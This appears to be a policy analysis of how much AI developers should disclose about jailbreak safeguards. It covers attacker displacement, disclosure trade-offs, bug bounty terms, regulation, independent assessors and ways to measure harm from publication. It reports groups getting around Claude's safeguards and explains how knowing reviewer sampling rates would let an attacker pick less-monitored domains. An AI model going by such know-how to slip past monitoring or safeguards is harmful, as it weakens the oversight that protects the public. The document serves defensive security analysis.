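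A shared minimum standard would leave attackers fewer weak models to move to, which would reduce the difference between private and public gain. FAR.AI has proposed one, built from defences that some developers already use. It would help less against attackers who move to open-weight models already in circulation.

There is no good direct evidence that safeguards have moved misuse from one model to another. *Antipov's Хакеры массово бойкотируют ChatGPT, Claude и Gemini (2026)*, a story on a Russian security news site, reports in its headline that hackers are boycotting the three products en masse. Even if they are, that wouldn't show how many of them found equally useful help elsewhere, or whether published information had influenced them.

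Other reporting suggests that many attackers haven't left. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) relays a WIRED story about attacks between May and August. The security company CrowdStrike found that four hacking groups mostly used versions of Claude, along with some open-weight DeepSeek models, and that all four got around the safeguards. Their use of both doesn't show that refusals by Claude drove anyone to DeepSeek.

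Developers could look for attackers moving between their models by pooling their counts of blocked requests. When one developer strengthens its biology defences, the others could check whether blocked biology requests on their own models rise faster than those in other domains. To separate the effect of publication from that of the safeguard itself, the first developer could introduce the safeguard a few weeks before announcing it. A rise elsewhere that began only after the announcement would suggest that attackers were reacting to the announcement. This method would miss anyone who had moved to an open-weight model on their own computer.

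## Deciding how much detail to publish

Most people who read a safeguard description aren't attackers. Some will help the developer and others will criticise it, and both can improve the defences. The developer has to weigh this benefit against the risk that publishing increases expected loss. The increase ranges from zero to 100%, depending on the contest and on what attackers can find out for themselves.

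### What publication brings

Publishing more detail about a defence can reduce misuse even if it speeds up attackers more than honest outside researchers, because the researchers report the gaps they find. Suppose a classifier has a gap that attackers would find after 40 days on average and researchers after 60, with both searching at random. The developer closes the gap as soon as it gets a report. Attackers find the gap first 60% of the time and can then exploit it for another 60 days on average, so the expected period of misuse is 36 days. Now suppose the developer publishes a list of what the classifier should block, which halves the attackers' average search to 20 days but shortens the researchers' only to 45. Attackers now find the gap first 69% of the time, but the expected period of misuse falls to 31 days because researchers report the gap sooner.

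If attackers need a days on average and researchers r, the expected period is r²/(a + r). In this example, publication pays if it brings the researchers' time below about 50 days. (This and the later calculations for invented examples are original.)

A public severity scale can settle arguments about how much a jailbreak matters. After the June suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic pointed out that developers had no agreed standard for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first, and governments had none for deciding when to act. With a common scale, a third party can score a jailbreak and compare its score with the developer's.

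Rivals can copy a defence if they can read how it works. In the earlier example of a deterred attacker who turned to a rival's model, the rival's weak biology defences raised the expected harm from 0.10 to 0.30. If the rival copied the stronger defence and cut the attacker's chance of success to 20%, the expected harm would fall back to 0.10. The developer that published the defence would see none of this reduction in its own misuse figures.

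Publication can also pressure a developer to defend a neglected domain. Suppose the developer in the running example puts 60 units into biology, 30 into cyber, 8 into chemical and 2 into fraud. Attackers who know this can use their 40 units to take every domain except biology and win 0.50 of the total value. If critics persuade the developer to return to the proportional split, the loss falls to 0.40.

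But pressure can also make an allocation worse. A scandal about scams might push a developer with a proportional split to move ten units from biology to fraud. Attackers could then take biology for about 40 units, and the loss would rise to 0.50. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes a real case of effort following pressure. Anthropic runs an open reporting channel for cyber jailbreaks but a restricted one for jailbreaks that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure after the June episode, not to the severity of the risks.

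Only this last benefit depends on publishing how the developer divides its effort. Researchers looking for gaps mainly need to know what the defences cover, rivals need the mechanism, and people arguing about severity need the scale. A developer can therefore get most of the benefits while keeping most of the allocation private.

### The argument over security by obscurity

Computer security specialists have argued for decades about secrecy, mostly the secrecy of designs and flaws. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the law professor Peter Swire tried to explain why they tend to favour openness while armies favour secrecy. In his model, the value of hiding a defence depends on how many attacks there are, how much attackers learn from each one and share, and how much the defender can change the defence between attacks. For example, a covered pit stops the first soldier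 who reaches it, but not those who saw the first one fall in. A program sold to the public faces thousands of attacks by people who share what they learn, so hiding its defences soon achieves little.

A public AI model is in much the same position, except that its developer can change the safeguards for every user at once, while a software company has to wait for customers to install an update. This difference favours secrecy. The leak threshold calculated earlier helps to judge whether the developer changes the safeguards often enough for secrecy to work.

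Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) ask in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* which lessons from this debate apply to AI. They concede that hiding how a well-built system works can make it harder to attack. But they object to relying on secrecy, because it creates a false sense of security and because, in the field's experience, closed systems end up less robust. The longer version of their paper also cites the security writer Bruce Schneier's point that publishing source code helps only if people study it and developers fix bugs promptly.

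The security field's preference for openness goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy has the whole system. The users keep only the key secret, and they can easily change it if it leaks. In the Lotto game, the rule for randomising corresponds to the cipher and the current draw to the key, so Kerckhoffs's principle supports publishing the rule and redrawing often. It gives less support than it seems to for publishing a fixed allocation, which has no key. Once attackers know the allocation, the developer can't restore secrecy without rebuilding its defences.

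Hall and colleagues also want developers to state precisely what a system doesn't protect against, so that anyone who thinks of a threat can check whether the developer has dealt with it. For jailbreaks, this would mean naming the domains that have no classifier. Both a hospital choosing a model and an attacker could use such a list. They also identify a related difficulty that has no good parallel in ordinary security. AI developers build systems to score well on chosen measures, and a measure becomes easier to game once people know it.

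Jailbreaks may also be harder to repair than most software flaws. A programmer can correct a faulty line of code, but retraining a classifier may make it block more harmless requests, as Anthropic found in June. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google cites the long-term effort of fixing jailbreaks as a reason not to run disclosure programmes for them. They reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Both sides may be right about different jailbreaks.

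Slow repair can reverse the result of the earlier calculation. If the developer needs 180 days to close the gap after a report, the expected period of misuse is 200 days without publication. Publishing the same list saves attackers 20 days and researchers 15, which raises the expected period to 205 days. When repair is this slow, attackers almost always find the gap before it closes, so the list helps only if it saves researchers more days than it saves attackers.

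Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that tests AI systems, generally tells the developer about a serious flaw first and publishes within 60 days. This includes universal jailbreaks that have a specific, feasible fix. Transluce may withhold details that would mainly help attackers, especially for open-weight models and other systems that nobody can feasibly patch.

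### Confidentiality agreements and hidden marking schemes

Researchers can close gaps only if they can report them to someone who will act. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026 that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta excluded jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they had. SpaceXAI gave an email address, but Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply after using it to report a universal jailbreak in October 2025.

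OpenAI and Anthropic run bug bounties for jailbreaks related to weapons. Each company chooses which researchers can take part and requires them to sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid participants from revealing jailbreaks without its consent, even after it has fixed them. OpenAI's terms cover all prompts, answers, findings and communications. A participant whose jailbreak works on several companies' models might not be allowed to warn the other companies.

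Participants also can't see the rubric that the developer uses to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Developers like to report that their models withstood outside testing, so they have an incentive to rate jailbreaks as less serious. Readers learn little from a statement that testers found no universal jailbreak if they don't know what would have counted as one.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a deadline. Their proposed agreements would also allow reports to governments and to other affected developers. They want rubrics detailed enough for an expert to apply, with appeals to an independent assessor. In the longer term, they propose a clearing house modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. It would publish the number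 and severity of jailbreaks for each model and how long each took to fix. A developer needs these figures to judge whether openness does more good than harm.

The two writers know the system well but aren't neutral. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, and both have had frustrating experiences with reporting. But one existing programme suggests their main demands are workable. Anthropic's channel for Fable 5 cyber jailbreaks, which offers no payment, requires no confidentiality agreement, lets researchers publish once they have agreed the timing, and allows them to tell other developers.

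Better reporting terms would not oblige a developer to publish its allocation, except for what a rubric reveals about the outcomes it fears most.

### What the law requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, completed in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those who sign its safety and security chapter write a framework for managing severe risks and a report on each model that poses them. They give both to the European Commission's AI Office, generally without redactions. They publish only summaries, and only to the extent that publication helps to assess or reduce the risks. They may leave out anything that would undermine their safeguards, along with "sensitive commercial information".

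California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework for catastrophic risks and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments and the role outside evaluators played in them. They may redact text where necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or "the national security of the United States", or to comply with other laws. They must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

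New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed "appropriate redactions" for reasons including public safety and trade secrets. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that bring it close to California's law.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit the California law and the EU code (OpenAI, 2026). The California law, the EU code and the New York law all let developers withhold safeguard details on safety grounds, and none requires them to publish their effort or the strength of their defences by domain. The law therefore leaves most of the decision to the developer. The rules also deal with severe harms, such as help with weapons and major cyberattacks, so they do little to inform people about domains like fraud, where the public knows least.

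Redactions can reveal where defences are weak. If a developer publishes resistance figures for biology and cyber but redacts the figure for chemical, attackers will guess that chemical is weak. Redacting the figure in every domain is safer, even where it is high.

### Showing the allocation only to assessors or governments

Swire's model has a category for information that would greatly help both attackers and defenders. The usual approach is to share such information only with trusted defenders. Suppose the developer in the running example shows its fixed allocation to assessors, and this creates a 5% chance that attackers obtain it. The expected loss rises by 0.01, compared with 0.20 if the developer publishes the allocation and attackers could not have learned it otherwise.

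Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a similar justification. Some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company shows it to evaluators, who share evidence and their conclusions. On 15 October it announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to redact certain sensitive ones, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

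METR soon had to work within those redaction rights when it wrote *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely state its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that the report had been redacted and whether its findings depended on the redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A similar report on jailbreak defences would give readers its conclusions, but they would have to take many of the reasons on trust.

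That is still more open than the earlier arrangement for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR first wrote a private report for each developer, and could then disclose only the non-public information that the developers approved.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November 2026: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of its six-week project:

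- OpenAI sees the report before release and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information.
- Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Transluce can state publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.
- A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the complete findings.

According to Apollo Research, OpenAI also may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

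Critics think the access is too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

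A more basic limit is that OpenAI's first assessments concern how models behave during training and internal use, so they are unlikely to examine how the company divides its jailbreak defences among domains. They are still a precedent for the terms of such a review.

Governments can see more than the public. In June Anthropic promised designated US government partners early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards. It also promised to notify them of significant jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards it builds in response, so that the partners can test those safeguards independently.

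An assessor's public verdict also reveals part of the allocation. Confirming that every domain meets a fixed minimum weakens the defence only slightly, as calculated earlier. But if the assessor approves three domains by name and leaves out the fourth, attackers learn which one to target. An assessor who finds a weak domain could report it to the developer and a regulator immediately, and name it publicly only after the developer fixes it or a deadline passes.

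### The decision, one item at a time

A developer rarely has to choose between publishing everything and nothing. It can take each item of information through the same six steps:

1. List what people already know. This includes the developer's older documents, outsiders' test results, and anything a user can learn from a few requests.
2. Estimate what publication would save attackers. Compare the time they would need to find the item out with the time it will stay true. If all attackers in the running example learn a fixed, proportional allocation after four of the 40 days it lasts, publishing it on the first day adds a tenth of 0.20 to the loss, or 0.02.
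3. Check for winner-take-all features. If the steepness of the contest is 2 or less, publishing a proportional allocation costs nothing in the model.
4. Check displacement. Work out where attackers would go if the item put them off, and whether they would do more harm there.
5. Count the benefits, but only those that depend on this item.
6. Choose the audience and the timing. Start with the smallest group that could deliver the benefit, and widen it when the item goes out of date or the developer has fixed the problem.

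The benefits of publishing can outweigh the attackers' saving if the allocation is poor. Take the lopsided split of 60, 30, 8 and 2 units, and suppose that attackers again learn a secret allocation after four of the 40 days. The average loss is 0.47 if the developer keeps the split secret. If the developer publishes it, the loss is 0.50 if nobody objects and 0.40 if critics get it corrected at once. Publishing is therefore better than secrecy when the chance of a correction is above 30%. If assessors got the split corrected in private, the loss would be 0.38, so a developer unsure of its priorities should try assessors first, if they have enough influence to change its mind.

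If the allocation is already right, outsiders have to help in another way, such as by reporting weaknesses that the developer can fix. In the earlier mix of skilled groups and casual misusers, publication raised the total loss from 0.335 to 0.40. To offset that increase, outsiders' reports would have to make all the developer's defences about 19% stronger. An improvement that large seems possible for a new set of classifiers but unlikely for one that researchers have already tested for a year.

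The table applies the steps to six items. The entries are judgements based on what Anthropic, OpenAI and outside testers have already published, and another developer might reasonably change some of them.

| Item | What attackers already have | What publication would save them | Main benefit | Audience and timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domains covered | Announcements and block notices | Minutes | Researchers and customers know what to expect | Public, at launch |
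| Red-teaming hours by domain | A few totals, mainly for cyber | Some guesswork about priorities | Pressure on neglected domains | Public in broad bands, exact hours to assessors |
| Measured resistance by domain | Scattered tests, many of older or weaker models | Days or weeks of testing | Comparison of models and domains | Assessors and governments at once; public as a minimum, or once new safeguards are in place |
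| Exact thresholds | A rough boundary, from probing | Hours, until the next change | Little beyond what examples of blocked uses provide | Assessors; public gets examples |
| Sampling rates for review | Almost nothing | Possibly months | Evidence that monitoring takes place | Public learns that review happens; assessors get the rates |
| Open gaps | Whatever attackers have found | Up to the whole search | Repair | Developers and governments first; public after repair or a deadline |

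Measured resistance is the hardest case, because customers and regulators need this figure most, and it also comes closest to telling attackers how much effort different attacks require. Waiting to publish it until the developer has replaced the safeguards removes most of the danger, because the figure is then out of date. But a new model may still run the old classifiers, in which case the old figure still applies to them.

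Red-teaming hours are less revealing because they measure the developer's effort rather than the strength of the resulting defences. A domain with few hours may still be well protected by a classifier built for another purpose. But if the developer publishes a zero, attackers learn that nobody has tested that domain, so the developer should do at least some testing there before it publishes the bands.

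Sampling rates, the shares of conversations that reviewers read in each domain, deserve more protection than such an obscure detail might seem to need. If reviewers read 2% of conversations in a domain, an attacker has a 10% chance of having at least one read after about five conversations, compared with about 21 conversations if reviewers read 0.5%. An attacker who knew the rates could choose the safer domain and decide how many conversations to risk on one account. Learning the rates by probing would be very hard. A developer that redraws the rates every week could still publish the long-run odds of drawing each one.

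How much to publish about open gaps depends mostly on how long they take to repair. A developer could publish the number of open gaps and their average age without naming any of them. This would show whether it repairs gaps promptly, and attackers would learn little beyond the fact that gaps exist.

### How to detect a mistake

A developer can test a document before publishing it by recruiting red teams of similar skill, giving the draft to a random half of them, and letting every team choose which domains to attack. If the developer scores each success by the value of the domain, the difference between the two groups' scores estimates how much the document adds to the expected loss. If only the teams with the draft move towards thinly defended domains, the document is helping attackers find them.

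Small trials will detect only large effects. If attackers search at random, a trial needs about 65 successful jailbreaks across both groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that the document halves the time needed to find one, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. To detect a reduction of a quarter, it needs about 380. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would yield far fewer universal jailbreaks than that, so the developer would have to count lesser successes or use a weaker model with the same pattern of defences.

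Teams without the draft may already know much of its content from other sources. This doesn't distort the comparison if attackers know it too, but professional testers probably know more than casual misusers do, so the trial could understate how much the draft would help a beginner. Teams with the draft could also distort the comparison by spending too long on whatever it mentions. The developer shouldn't reuse teams for a second trial, because they will have learned the defences.

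After publication, a developer can watch for shifts in blocked traffic. If it publishes the details for different domains in a random order, some weeks apart, it can compare each domain with those whose details are still secret. A rise in blocked requests could be harmless, however, because journalists, students and honest researchers will try out the safeguards they have just read about. Updating a classifier also changes the count even if nobody behaves differently, so the developer should leave the classifiers alone during the comparison or run the old version alongside the new one. News events and new model releases can change traffic in every domain at once.

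Real attackers may also be too few to notice. If a domain has 10,000 blocked requests a week and attackers send 200 of them, doubling the attacks raises the total by only 2%. Counting accounts with repeated blocks would be more informative than counting blocked requests. Neither count includes successful jailbreaks, which matter most, because they don't produce a block. The developer would have to look for those in samples of the conversations that weren't blocked.

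Time to first bypass, the period between a release and the first confirmed jailbreak, is easy for outsiders to track but hard to interpret. If many people search independently and at random, doubling their number halves the expected time to the first success, even though the defence is just as strong. Publishing a safeguard description may attract more searchers, many of them researchers who will report what they find. Better attack tools also shorten the time. A stronger safeguard introduced with the description lengthens it, which could hide any harm from publication.

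Hours of effort per bypass are a better measure than days since release, if testers are willing to record their hours. The developer should also record who found each bypass and whether anyone had misused it before it was reported. If first bypasses come sooner but a larger share come from honest researchers, publication may be working as intended. If investigators keep finding that attackers had used a bypass for weeks before the first report, the developer should consider publishing less about that domain or repairing it faster.
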